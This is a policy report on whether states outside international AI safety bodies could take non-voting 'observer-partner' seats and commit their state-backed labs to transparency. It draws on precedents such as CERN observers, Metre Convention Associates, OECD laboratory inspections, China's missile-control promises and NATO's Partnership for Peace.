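# States without a vote in international AI safety bodies: how observer-partners could commit state-backed labs to transparency

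## What an observer-partner is, and who attends today's AI bodies

Governments have been setting up international AI safety bodies since about 2023, but some states with advanced AI programmes do not belong to them. An observer-partner is one possible way to bring such a state in. It attends the body's meetings without a vote and promises that the AI labs it owns, funds or directs will meet the body's transparency standards. In exchange, it can speak at meetings and receives at least some of the papers.

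Observer-partner status is a proposal, and no known AI body offers it as of December 2026. The term is a descriptive label with no standing in law. Many organisations seat states that cannot vote, and states sometimes promise to follow rules they did not help make. An observer-partner's promise would be unusual because it concerns somebody else's conduct. A government can answer for its own delegation fairly easily, but whether it can answer for a lab depends on its control over that lab, which varies considerably. A state-backed lab is an AI developer that a government owns, mainly funds or can direct. A private company does not become one just by having its offices in the country.

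A transparency standard is a rule on what a lab must disclose, to whom, when and in what detail. The level of detail is easy to neglect. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, a number of companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025. These are public documents in which a company explains how it will reduce risk as its models reach different levels of capability. There was no agreement on how detailed they should be. Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, a commentary for the think tank IAPS (the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy), counted three companies that had published a framework by that autumn, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and found limited consensus on what a safety framework was. A state that promised its labs' compliance on those terms could therefore meet its commitment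 if they published almost any document.

### How the seat compares with others

The plain observer is the easiest to describe, because organisations write the terms down. The *Rules of Procedure* (2024) of International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, sets out typical terms. A non-member state writes to the chair of the Council, the chair tells the Council, and the Council decides whether to admit it as an observer. The observer may then speak and make statements, and it receives the meeting documents, the minutes and the Council's decisions. It cannot vote, and the terms do not cover what it does at home.

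Other seats ask for more, or give more.

| Status | Place in the body | Part in decisions | What the state owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting member | Full | Yes, by vote or by consensus | Whatever the body asks of its members |
| Associate | Technical work | Less than a full member's | Usually a fee, and respect for the technical rules |
| Observer | Meetings and some documents | None | Often nothing |
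| Adherent | Not a member, and may have no seat | None | Following the rules it has promised to follow |
| Observer-partner | Meetings and some documents | None | Making its state-backed labs meet the transparency standards |

The status most similar to observer-partner is adherent. An adherent also accepts rules without joining, but its commitment need not cover any lab, and it may never attend the meetings where members discuss the rules. An observer-partner attends those meetings and can contribute to the discussion.

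Suppose a state owns a lab that trains large models, and the body it attends without a vote expects labs to publish their test results before releasing a model. The state's officials come to the meetings, read the drafts and object to a clause, but the members vote to keep it. The state then has to tell its lab to publish, someone has to find out whether the lab did, and the members have to decide what happens if it did not. The arrangement can fail at any of these steps, and the vote is the only one the state is excluded from by design.

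The example also shows that the bare definition leaves a question open. Members can change a standard after the outsider has accepted it, so any real agreement would have to settle whether the promise covers only the standards as they stood when the state gave it, or also whatever the members adopt later. A promise limited to the existing standards goes out of date, while one that includes later standards commits the state to rules that are not yet written and that it cannot vote on.

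### Why the idea comes up

Adan, Guest and Araujo wrote just before the first meeting of what was then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, held in San Francisco in November 2024. An AI safety institute is a government office, whatever its official name, that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. They named China, "most notably", and the United Arab Emirates among the countries outside the network whose AI development was close to the frontier (the most capable general-purpose models of the time).

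They argued for admitting more countries because an autonomous cyberattack, or a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, could harm a country regardless of which meetings its officials attend. They also expected a wider membership to bring money and staff, make the group more legitimate, and lower the chance that jurisdictions write incompatible rules. But they noted that newcomers may know less about AI safety or have weaker cybersecurity, which makes advanced joint work harder, and that sitting members may not want to work with a rival. China was the clearest case, since the United States in particular had raised concerns about Chinese misuse of AI.

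People often confuse two fears about admitting a rival state. The rival could use a vote to steer the body's decisions, and it could use the body's papers to learn how other countries' models work or how to get more dangerous abilities out of its own. Taking away its vote addresses only the first fear.

So the members would still have to sort the papers, and Adan and colleagues give a rough idea of how. They list material an institute might want to withhold, including details of a model's architecture, techniques for eliciting capabilities (getting a model to show in a test everything it can do), and test results that bear on national security, such as how well a model assists with cyberattacks. Other material carries very little risk: how a country set up its institute, which models evaluators should test and for what, the software for running the tests, and the definition of an AI incident.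 A state without a vote could receive only this low-risk material and still be a useful participant, because that is what it would need to test its own labs' models in a comparable way.

The promise about labs addresses another problem. Some companies already give the British and American institutes sensitive information, including access to models before release. Adan and colleagues think a key reason is probably that the companies are based in those countries and so feel pressure from their governments. They note that the Network has no equivalent way to get companies to comply. If they are right, such a body cannot expect much from a lab in a country outside it unless that country's government presses the lab. This is the strongest practical argument for making the state, and not only the lab, a party to the promise. The promise still depends on how much influence the government has over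 the lab and whether the government is willing to use that influence.

### The Network

At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the Network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to a UK government press release that month, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The ten members stayed the same: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, France, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Kenya. China and the United Arab Emirates are not members.

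Who decides is less clear. In 2024, Adan and colleagues found no formal procedure for determining eligibility or making decisions, and thought the Network was better understood as a gathering of separate entities than as an entity itself. It had no secretariat of its own; the British and American institutes did that work. The 2025 announcement adds a coordinator, but no voting rule or observer status. Because the Network may not vote at all, offering a seat without a vote is slightly odd. An outsider would lack a part in the consensus, which is harder to see than a missing vote and probably easier to soften.

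Outsiders can take part in the Network's meetings. Industry leaders and civil society organisations joined its 2026 meeting in Seoul, held alongside the International Conference on Machine Learning, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI). Some states also take part without a seat of their own. Germany and Italy signed at Seoul in 2024, but Adan and colleagues listed them as participating only through the European Union. They mention regional institutes as a way to represent many more countries without each having to build its own. A regional seat would spare small countries some expense, but it would do little to solve the problem of a state with large labs and strained relations with the members.

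The bigger obstacle for an observer-partner is that the Network produces guidance useful for checking a lab, rather than rules on what the lab must disclose. Its first best-practice document, completed around the time of the Seoul meeting, is described by AISI as guidance for third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test AI models. It covers how to define the aim of a test, choose suitable benchmarks, keep results comparable, elicit a model's capabilities, and log and debug the runs.

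Canada's institute came closer to the subject in a separate piece, though that too concerned what information evaluators should share. The institute argued that they should be as open as possible about a test's purpose and method, but hold back sensitive material such as datasets on chemical or biological hazards and details of successful attacks on a model's safeguards. Adan and colleagues said in 2024 that the Network was not a standard-setting body, though they hoped it would build consensus that formal standard-setters could use. Judging by its published work so far, the Network has no transparency standards for labs, so a state that wanted to promise its labs' compliance with such standards would first have to ask the Network to write them.

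### A scientific panel, a treaty and a bilateral channel

China does have a place in the process behind the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the scientific evidence on the risks of general-purpose AI. About 30 states, including China, have nominated experts to a panel that advises the report's chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. According to the preface to the 2025 edition, the independent experts who wrote the report, led by the chair, had full discretion over its content. So no government on the panel has a deciding vote, and China's nominee has the same standing as Britain's. This is probably easier to arrange because the panel comments on a scientific text, and a government that nominates someone to it promises nothing about its labs.

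Outsiders can have a larger role in treaty-making. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 European states, adopted a convention on AI in May 2024. Its observer states (Canada, the Holy See, Japan, Mexico and the United States) helped draft it, as did several non-observers such as Australia and Israel. These states could also sign it. The preamble to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024) mentions "other signatories" alongside the member states and recognises the value of extending cooperation to further countries. An outsider could therefore argue over the wording before deciding whether to accept the convention, which also has a broad exception for national security. An observer-partner would be in a weaker position, at least under the wider kind of promise, because it would have agreed in advance to accept whatever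 the members decided.

The AI dialogue between the United States and China, which includes a channel for incidents, is bilateral, so it has no wider membership for a third state to observe.

### WAICO

China founded the newest body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and the Western states are outside it. China proposed it in July 2025, and on 16 July 2026 representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where the organisation will have its headquarters. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation meant to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

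The first signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam followed on 30 and 31 July, as listed in CCTV News' *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026), a notice from China's state broadcaster. By November the Chinese foreign ministry was giving the number of founding members as 38. (Twenty-nine and eight make 37. Either one more country signed later or the ministry counts China on top of the original 29; its own wording in July allows both readings.)

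The organisation still had to be set up after the agreement was signed. On 6 November the Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress approved the agreement. Three days later a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that China was the first country to do so and invited more states to join. According to *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, a Xinhua news agency report by 曹 and 孙 (2026), he also described the organisation as still in preparation and said its work would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for Global South countries.

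It is not yet clear what an outsider may do in WAICO. No public text of the agreement has been found in English, Chinese or Russian, so it is not possible to confirm whether it provides for observers or how its members vote. Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026) carries the full Chinese decision, which is a single sentence approving the agreement, without the agreement's text. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law who cites the agreement article by article, reports that Article 5(1) creates only two organs, a Council and a Secretariat, and that the Council makes the decisions.

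In a commentary published a year before the agreement, CGTN (2025), the Chinese state broadcaster's international channel, had promised a more elaborate structure, with a "tiered and phased membership pathway" and voting rights for companies. Tiers could leave room for an observer-partner. Votes for companies would create nearly the opposite arrangement, because labs would take part in decisions while some states might not. Nothing published since confirms either feature, so the commentary is better evidence of what Chinese state media wanted readers to expect than of what the founders signed.

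WAICO may one day write standards. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists harmonising technical standards, making AI systems interoperable and supporting open-source software among WAICO's main functions. RCC is a communications body of post-Soviet states, six of which had signed. Harmonised technical standards need not oblige a lab to disclose anything, and no published description of WAICO mentions such a duty. Magliveras suggests, however, that WAICO could produce binding principles and guidelines without a further treaty. If it did, a Western government with its own lab might have to consider a seat without a vote in Shanghai, reversing the arrangement discussed in this report.

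At least one country belongs to both groups. India's World, a foreign affairs publication, lists Kenya among WAICO's founders, and Kenya has been in the Network since 2024. According to the same article, no Western or strongly Western-aligned country is among the founders, and none is expected to join. Kenya's double membership shows that joining one group does not bar a state from the other, so Chinese leadership of WAICO would not by itself rule out a Chinese seat in the Network. It is weaker evidence about whether the Network's members would offer China a seat, because Kenya is not a rival of the United States and nobody counts it among the countries near the AI frontier.

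At WAICO's launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), a report by Kenya's public broadcaster, KBC. He was objecting to a handful of countries or companies governing AI. An observer-partner would have a seat but no vote, and whether that would meet his objection depends on how much influence a state can have without voting.

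### The nearest proposal

In the same 2024 commentary, IAPS came closest to proposing this arrangement, though its terms can mislead. Adan and colleagues proposed three tiers of membership for the Network. Core members would be countries with an established institute, and they would vote, lead working groups and see everything the members share. Associate members would join working groups, see selected material and sit in on some decisions without voting. Observer members could be other governments, universities, companies, international organisations or individuals. They would contribute expertise to particular projects but have no formal part in decisions.

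The associate tier was meant mainly for countries whose work on AI safety is just beginning. It was also meant for countries that do substantial safety work but that core members are reluctant to bring closer, because of weak cybersecurity or for geopolitical reasons. China was the example. As an associate, it could cooperate where interests overlap, without committing core members to deal with it on subjects such as human rights. There was a partial precedent at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, where the British hosts invited Chinese government representatives to some meetings but not others.

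If even that went too far, the Network could leave out the Chinese government and admit particular Chinese institutions or people as observers. The candidates included scholars such as Andrew Yao and Xue Lan and a governance institute at Tsinghua University. Two other candidates had closer ties to the state. The China Academy for Information and Communications Technology is part of a government ministry and tests AI models on its own platform. The Shanghai AI Lab develops AI and has built a widely used evaluation platform and a safety benchmark. Adan and colleagues call the lab government-backed but don't specify whether the government owns, funds or directs it.

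The choice between those two routes affects which labs can be committed to transparency. A seat for the Shanghai AI Lab would bring in people who know how the models work and avoid the awkwardness of inviting a government. But the lab cannot commit the other labs that the same government supports, and it may have to break its own promise if the government tells it to. A seat for the government would cause more political trouble, but the government's promise could in principle cover every lab the state owns, funds or directs.

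The associate tier lacks that promise. Associates would have to take an active part in the working groups and share relevant information, but those duties fall on the state's own officials. Elsewhere in the commentary, Adan and colleagues suggest that a company should have to show that it takes safety seriously before it becomes an observer, at a minimum by complying with the voluntary commitments that companies had made at the White House and in Seoul. This would give companies a reason to make such commitments and keep them. Applying the same condition to a government, and extending it to the labs that government backs, would very nearly create an observer-partner. IAPS did not take that step, and the Network has not publicly adopted the tiers.

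Adan and colleagues' advice on sensitive information would limit the disclosures that could be required for such a seat. They advised against having companies share unreleased models or confidential details with the whole Network, since some of that material was unsuitable even for certain core members. Technical details could help others copy a dangerous capability, and members' cybersecurity was uneven. A Chinese lab could fairly refuse to give the group what an American lab gives only to the US and UK governments. The standard would therefore have to be limited to what a lab can publish or safely show to many governments at once, or the body would need a separate, more private way of checking.

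They also suggested a modest way to start. Working groups with a fixed end date and a single product, such as a new safety test, could include Chinese institutions or companies on a trial basis. If the cooperation went badly, the trouble would end with the project, and the members would have learned something before deciding whom to admit to the next one. Such a trial would show whether the two sides can build a test together, but not whether a government can make its labs disclose the results, unless the project also required the government to deliver a disclosure.

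## How states take part in technical bodies without a vote

Other international bodies have admitted states without a vote for decades, so we can see what those states promised and how well they kept their promises. The examples here are CERN (the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva), the treaty behind the international system of units, an agreement on chemical safety tests, China's promises about missile exports, and NATO's Partnership for Peace. The chemical agreement is the closest model for an observer-partner because participating governments answer for the conduct of laboratories.

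### CERN: a seat in return for a contribution

CERN's member states fund the laboratory and govern it through a Council. A non-member state can become an observer by making a "substantial contribution" to one of CERN's major projects, and the Council sets the minimum for each project. For the current upgrade of the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's largest particle accelerator, the minimum is 25 million Swiss francs. Admitting an observer requires a two-thirds majority of all member states, currently 17 of 25.

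The Council's resolution, published by CERN (2024), sets out the steps in Japan's admission. The Director-General wrote to Japan's diplomatic mission in April 2020 to explain the conditions. By June 2023 the two sides had agreed on Japanese equipment worth 23 million francs, 2 million short of the required contribution. In August 2024 KEK, Japan's accelerator research organisation, offered the remaining 2 million in cash, and Japan's science ministry confirmed that Japan wanted the seat. The Council granted it a month later. Japan got its seat after a research laboratory made up the shortfall, whereas an observer-partner would take its seat first and then have to persuade its laboratories to cooperate.

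Observers may attend the Council's open sessions and the items in its restricted sessions that concern their own projects. They may speak but not vote. The Council decided on Japan's application in a closed session, which observers have no right to attend.

The United States received observer status at CERN in 1997, when it agreed to provide $531 million in equipment and money for the LHC and its detectors. CERN could check this promise by using what it received. In March 2007, a focusing magnet built by Fermilab, a US government laboratory near Chicago, failed a pressure test in the LHC tunnel. Engineers traced the failure to a design error that earlier reviews had missed and repaired the magnets before the accelerator started. A transparency promise is harder to check this way, because a lab can leave something out of a report without causing any equipment to fail.

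Russia also held observer status in recognition of its LHC contributions (Tsesmelis, 2020). It had not broken any rule about its work on the accelerator, but the Council suspended its status in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, and ended CERN's cooperation agreement with Russia on 30 November 2024. Several hundred scientists at Russian institutes lost their formal link to CERN. CERN had earlier suspended Yugoslavia's observer status, in line with decisions by the United Nations and the European Union, according to its notice on Japan's first admission in the 1990s.

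CERN also did not break with Russia completely. The Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an intergovernmental laboratory at Dubna near Moscow, has had its observer status suspended since March 2022, according to Cernipedia's *CERN Observers*, but CERN kept its cooperation agreement with the institute. An AI body might likewise want to continue technical cooperation after suspending a state's seat, and writing that into the terms at the start would be easier than negotiating it during a crisis.

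Scientists can work at CERN even if their state has no seat on its Council. According to figures presented by Tsesmelis (2024), CERN had 414 users from institutes in China at the end of 2023, although China is neither a member nor an observer. That was about twice as many as from Canada, the next largest group among countries with no formal status. A seat mainly lets a government see how the Council runs the project and comment on it, and does not impose conditions on how the government's laboratories behave elsewhere.

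### The Metre Convention: comparing laboratories' measurements

Under the Metre Convention of 1875, states maintain common units of measurement. Member states vote in the General Conference on Weights and Measures, and the convention's permanent staff work at the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM). Since 1999 a state can also be an Associate of the General Conference. BIPM's *RMO Toolbox* describes this status as meant for states without well-established national measurement systems. To become an Associate, a state applies to the BIPM's director and pays its first annual subscription. Associate status is generally a first step towards membership, as is observer status in the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering.

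Associates send non-voting delegates to the General Conference, and their officials can attend the meetings of national laboratory directors. Only full members may propose candidates for the committee that supervises the BIPM's work. Associates still commit to "adhering to the Resolutions of the General Conference", according to BIPM's *Associates*.

That is a promise to follow decisions in which they have no vote, including those made after they join. In November 2018, for example, the members voted to redefine the kilogram, which until then had been the mass of a metal cylinder kept near Paris. Associates had no vote, but the new definition applied to their laboratories too. They had little reason to object, since a country gains nothing from having its own kilogram. But a state with a large AI lab might object to a new rule on publishing dangerous test results.

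The more useful part of the arrangement is a separate 1999 agreement between national measurement laboratories, which Associates' laboratories can join. It lets each laboratory show that its measurements can be trusted abroad. In a typical comparison, a coordinating laboratory sends the same object, such as a weight, to each participant in turn. Each participant measures it and reports a value with an uncertainty, the margin of error it claims. The organisers then calculate a reference value and publish how far each laboratory's result was from it.

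A common way to judge the result is to divide the difference by its uncertainty:

E = |x − r| / U

Here x is the laboratory's value, r is the reference value and U is the uncertainty of the difference between them, usually set so that about 95% of results should fall within it. If E is above 1, the laboratory has probably claimed to be more accurate than it is. For example, if a laboratory measures a weight as 60 micrograms heavier than the reference value and U is 40 micrograms, E is 1.5. The laboratory then has to find the error or report a larger uncertainty.

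Besides taking part in comparisons, a laboratory lists the measurements it can perform and how accurately. Experts from other laboratories, first in its own region and then elsewhere, review these claims and the quality system behind them. Approved claims enter a public database, which now holds about 25,000. If a laboratory can no longer support a claim, the claim comes out of the database until the laboratory solves the problem. The penalty is modest, but laboratories care about it because customers and regulators abroad rely on the listing.

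The state has a separate duty to pay a subscription, and it can lose its Associate status. BIPM's *Resolution 4*, from 2011, sets an Associate's subscription for the first five years on the same scale as a member's, with a minimum of 0.1% of the BIPM's annual budget. It also repeats the tests for whether an Associate is ready to become a member, which require its national laboratory to have signed the 1999 agreement, published comparison results and listed at least one reviewed capability.

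AI safety institutes could copy the comparisons fairly directly by having several institutes run the same test on the same model and publishing how far apart the results were. This would show whether a non-voting state's institute can test a model competently. It would show much less about whether a developer had disclosed all its results, because a measurement laboratory knows when it is taking part in a comparison and chooses which capabilities to list.

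### Chemical safety tests: inspecting the laboratories and then the inspectors

Before a company can sell a new pesticide or medicine, regulators usually want to see toxicity tests, and they have to trust laboratories they may never visit. In the 1970s, American investigators found that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, a large testing company, had produced unreliable and in some cases fraudulent safety data. Governments responded with rules known as Good Laboratory Practice (GLP), which cover how a laboratory plans, performs, records and reports a safety study, not protective clothing or accidents as the name might suggest.

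In 1981 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, created an agreement called Mutual Acceptance of Data, based on these rules. If a laboratory follows the OECD's test methods and GLP, regulators in the other participating countries must accept its data and cannot demand that the company repeat the test. They can still decide that the chemical is too dangerous. The OECD estimates that the agreement saves governments and chemical producers more than €309 million a year.

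#### How the checking works

Each government inspects the laboratories in its own country. The OECD's *Revised Guides for Compliance Monitoring Procedures for Good Laboratory Practice* (1995) describe two kinds of check. In a facility inspection, inspectors examine how the laboratory is managed, interview key staff and assess the quality of its data. In a study audit, they compare a particular report with the raw data to see whether the laboratory reported its results accurately and followed its own plan. A regulator in another part of the government can ask for a special audit if a submission looks suspicious.

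Because the inspectors may see commercial secrets and sometimes need to take sensitive documents away, governments must bind them to confidentiality. Inspection reports that still contain sensitive material go only to regulators and, where appropriate, to the laboratory and the company that paid for the study. Inspectors must have no financial or other interest in the laboratories they inspect. This kind of transparency gives a defined group of officials enough access to judge whether the published or submitted result is sound, without requiring everything to be published.

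A laboratory with minor faults has to correct them, and an inspector may return to check that it has. For serious faults, the authority can publish a statement about them, advise a regulator to reject the study, remove the laboratory from the national programme or go to court where the law allows. The laboratory can challenge the findings.

Other countries would still be relying on a foreign government's word, so the OECD has outsiders evaluate the government's inspection programme every ten years. A team visits the country and reports to the OECD's working group on GLP, where the national inspection authorities meet. If the programme fails, other countries need not accept test data from that country.

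#### How a non-member joins

The OECD Council opened the system to countries outside the organisation in 1997. A country joins in stages:

1. Its government declares that it will follow the agreement provisionally. From then on it must accept safety data from the OECD countries and full adherents whose programmes have passed evaluation, but they do not have to accept its data.
2. It sets up an inspection programme. Meanwhile its officials can attend the working group's meetings and training courses, and go along as observers when a team evaluates another country.
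3. Three experts chosen by the working group visit and evaluate the programme.
4. If the working group is satisfied, the Council can invite the country to become a full adherent. Other participants must then accept its data too.

In the OECD's provisional stage, a newcomer takes on a duty before it receives the main benefit. But it also gets training and can watch how others carry out inspections while it is still developing its own inspection programme.

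Seven non-members are full adherents: Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand. Full adherence can be limited to some products. Argentina's covers only industrial chemicals, pesticides and biocides (substances that kill or control harmful organisms), according to the OECD's undated list of each country's status, *National GLP Compliance Monitoring Programmes*.

The same list shows that OECD members are not exempt from the check. Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Iceland, Latvia, Lithuania and Luxembourg are all members, but none had passed an evaluation. Acceptance of a country's data depends on how well it runs its inspection programme rather than on its vote in the Council, so these seven must accept data from India and Brazil, which need not accept theirs in return.

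#### What India did

The Indian government set up an inspection authority in 2002 and certified the first laboratories in 2004. Because India was not yet a full adherent, laboratories that wanted wider recognition had to apply to inspectors from countries such as Germany, the Netherlands or Switzerland. According to the Department of Science and Technology's *Impact Analysis of National GLP Program*, this was cumbersome and expensive, and only some countries accepted the results.

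India became a full adherent in March 2011. It had 15 certified laboratories in 2010 and 50 by April 2020. They carried out 12,808 GLP studies in the financial year 2018–19 and had attracted customers from 48 countries. Thirty-six of the laboratories reported investing a total of 11.4 billion rupees after they adopted the rules, compared with an initial investment of 4.5 billion. These figures come from the government department that runs the programme, which has an interest in presenting it as a success, but they suggest that many laboratories thought the recognition was worth the cost.

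The department also reported that it had 28 inspectors, including trainee observers and technical experts, who each took part in six or seven inspections a year. That is fewer than 200 assignments, and even fewer inspections if some were done by more than one person. The inspectors could therefore audit only a small share of the studies, so they rely on laboratories knowing that their records may be checked.

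An OECD team evaluated the programme again in 2022. The team's leader was Fadhilah Hasbullah, an official from Malaysia's health ministry, according to India's Department of Science and Technology. Malaysia isn't an OECD member either, so an official from one non-voting state was judging the work of another. The previous evaluation was in 2010, so the interval was 12 years rather than 10. The OECD had postponed all its visits in 2020 and 2021 because of COVID-19.

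By then only three of India's 52 certified laboratories belonged to the government, so most of the evidence is about a government supervising private companies. When the state owns the laboratory, the inspectors and the people they inspect may answer to the same ministers. India's authority is part of the science department, and its inspectors come from government laboratories, universities and other publicly funded institutions. The outside evaluation matters more when the state owns the laboratory, but a visit every ten years would be a weak check on a lab that releases several AI models a year.

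#### How much say an adherent has

Full adherents have the same rights and obligations as OECD countries under the agreement, which in practice gives them a substantial role in technical work. They send evaluators to other countries, as Malaysia did, and they can hold office. An Indian official, Ekta Kapoor, was vice-chair of the working group in 2021 and 2022, according to the Department of Science and Technology's *India designated Vice-Chair of OECD Working Group on GLP*. She later appeared in the OECD's list of national programmes as "Chair", apparently of the same group.

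But the OECD Council adopts and changes the underlying rules, and adherents aren't members of the Council. The Council also decides whom to admit, which required a consensus among the OECD countries, the trade publication AgroPages reported when India joined. Members can avoid being bound by a Council decision by abstaining, according to the OECD's *Council Acts on Mutual Acceptance of Data*. Adherents can't abstain because they have no vote, so they need some other way to object to a change.

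An AI body could divide its work similarly. Members would keep the power to adopt transparency standards, while observer-partners would help write the test methods and join the teams that evaluate national inspectorates, including those of voting members. This would give a non-voting state real influence over how the standards work. It would also expose members to scrutiny by a rival, which some may be less willing to accept than scrutinising the rival themselves.

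#### What this leaves unproved

The system has a way to find faults at both levels, and governments are willing to base their own regulatory decisions on the results. This is better evidence of compliance than the evaluation record or the growth in Indian laboratories. All seven full adherents passed an evaluation, but a country cannot become one without passing, and the growth in laboratories does not measure how often they break the rules. Governments can also refuse some data. According to a British guidance document, *Selection and use of GLP test sites located outside the UK*, participants have no obligation to accept data from a facility that its national authority does not inspect periodically.

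The incentive would be the hardest part to copy. A chemical company saves money when foreign regulators accept its tests. An AI lab gets no comparable benefit unless the members require safety tests before a model enters their markets and agree to accept tests done abroad. Even then, a state-backed lab that does not sell to those markets would gain little. The chemical system also had agreed test methods to enforce, while AI evaluators are still developing theirs.

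### China's missile promises

The Missile Technology Control Regime is an informal group of states that restrict exports of missiles and missile technology. Seven Western-aligned powers announced it in 1987. Under its strictest guidelines, members should almost never export rockets or drones that can carry a payload of 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. Members decide by consensus and apply the guidelines through their own laws. The regime has no inspectorate. Any state may promise to follow the guidelines without joining.

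China made that promise under pressure from US sanctions. In June 1991 the United States sanctioned two state-owned Chinese companies, China Great Wall Industry Corporation and China Precision Machinery Import-Export Corporation, over missile-related transfers to Pakistan. That November China told US Secretary of State James Baker that it would follow the guidelines, and it confirmed this in writing in February 1992. The United States lifted the sanctions the next month.

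In August 1993 the United States concluded that China had sent Pakistan equipment related to the M-11, a short-range ballistic missile, and imposed new sanctions on Chinese entities. China denied breaking its earlier promise. The dispute was partly technical. China gave the M-11's range as less than 300 kilometres with a payload heavier than 500 kilograms, but the missile could fly further with a lighter warhead.

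A joint statement in October 1994 dealt with this loophole. China agreed not to export ground-to-ground missiles with the "inherent capability" to carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, whatever payload the seller advertised. The United States then lifted the sanctions. The two sides still disagreed about what the original promise covered. China took it to cover the guidelines as they stood in 1987, but not necessarily the members' later revisions or their detailed list of controlled equipment. An observer-partner's promise could lead to the same dispute.

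The sequence then repeated itself:

- In November 2000 China promised not to help any country develop ballistic missiles capable of delivering nuclear weapons, and said it would publish export controls. The United States agreed to waive sanctions for earlier Chinese transfers to Pakistan and Iran.
- In September 2001 Washington imposed sanctions on another Chinese company, China Metallurgical Equipment Corporation, for transfers to Pakistan.
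- In August 2002 China published missile export regulations and a control list.
- In May 2003 the United States imposed sanctions on Norinco, a large state-owned arms company, over alleged missile-related assistance to Iran. China rejected the accusation.

China applied for membership in 2004. The members did not reach a consensus to admit it at their meeting in Seoul that October, mainly because the United States and some others doubted that China enforced its export controls. China is still not a member.

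The promises had some effect. China appears to have abandoned a planned sale of M-9 missiles to Syria, and by the end of the 1990s American complaints had largely shifted from complete missiles to components, materials and expertise. The 2002 regulations also gave Chinese officials a legal basis for stopping a sale. But the public record of violations comes mostly from American intelligence, and the United States both made the accusations and imposed the penalties. Without a neutral check, China could deny the accusations, and outsiders had little means of settling the dispute.

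State ownership did not prevent the sales either, although the Chinese government ought to have been able to stop companies it owned. It may have lacked control over what they sold, or it may have approved the sales. Either would be a serious problem for an observer-partner. A government that lacks control needs better laws and inspectors, whereas one that approved the breach has to expect penalties from outside.

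### NATO's Partnership for Peace

NATO created the Partnership for Peace in January 1994 for European and former Soviet states outside the alliance. To join, a state signed a common framework document and then submitted a paper setting out what it would contribute and how it would meet the partnership's aims. NATO and the state used this paper to agree on an individual programme. The first aim in the framework document was "transparency in national defence planning and budgeting processes". Other aims included democratic control of the armed forces and the ability to operate alongside NATO troops.

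NATO's partners could take part in exercises, send liaison officers and discuss security with the allies. NATO also promised to consult any active partner that saw a direct threat to its security. It did not promise to defend partners, and they were not part of the consensus among allies that NATO's decisions require.

Signing the framework document alone subjected a defence ministry to little checking. In 1995 NATO added a more thorough procedure, the Planning and Review Process. Partners that volunteered for it answered a detailed survey about their forces, plans and budgets. NATO staff assessed the answers and discussed them with each partner. The two sides then agreed on goals and reviewed progress in the next two-year cycle. About 15 partners joined the first cycle. Russia signed the framework document in June 1994 but did not take part in the review, so it had accepted openness as an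 aim without accepting the main procedure for examining it.

The framework document set no penalty for a partner that kept its budget secret. NATO could reduce cooperation, but when it suspended practical cooperation with Russia in April 2014, it did so because Russia had annexed Crimea. As with CERN, the cause was a political conflict much larger than any failure to meet the terms of participation.

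Most of the assessments are not public, so it is hard to tell how well partners kept their promise on transparency. Their strongest reason to cooperate was probably the prospect of joining NATO. Sixteen of the 34 states that have taken part in the partnership later joined, from Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic in 1999 to Sweden in 2024. Many of them opened their defence planning to NATO and reformed it, but they were also preparing for membership, which would give them a vote and a defence guarantee. An AI body that never intends to offer a state full membership could not count on the same motive.

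### What the five cases have in common

| Arrangement | Say without a vote | Main promise | Who checks | Cost of a breach | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN observers | May speak on open items and their own project | Money or equipment | CERN, by receiving and testing it | Status depends on the contribution | US equipment delivered, with faults repaired; Russia's status lost over Ukraine |
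| Metre Convention Associates | Attend the General Conference | Pay, follow resolutions and support common units | Other laboratories, through comparisons and peer review | A laboratory's claim leaves the database; a state can lose its status | About 25,000 reviewed claims listed, from members and Associates together |
| Adherents to Mutual Acceptance of Data | Full part in technical work, none in the Council | Inspect laboratories and accept others' data | National inspectors, whom OECD teams evaluate | Regulators may refuse the data | All seven full adherents passed evaluation, as admission requires |
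| China and the missile regime | None inside the regime | Follow the export guidelines | Mainly US intelligence | US sanctions, often waived after a new promise | Repeated alleged breaches, some improvement in export controls |
| Partnership for Peace | Consultation with allies | Openness in defence plans and budgets, among other aims | NATO staff, for partners that volunteer | No fixed penalty | Mixed and mostly not public; 16 partners became allies |

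The promises that were routinely checked mostly concerned things technical staff could inspect, such as a magnet, a measurement or laboratory records. Broader political promises relied more on declarations. For example, Associates of the Metre Convention promise to follow future resolutions, but the comparisons check only what their laboratories can measure. Partnership for Peace lies in between, since some states let NATO review their plans and others accepted only the general aim.

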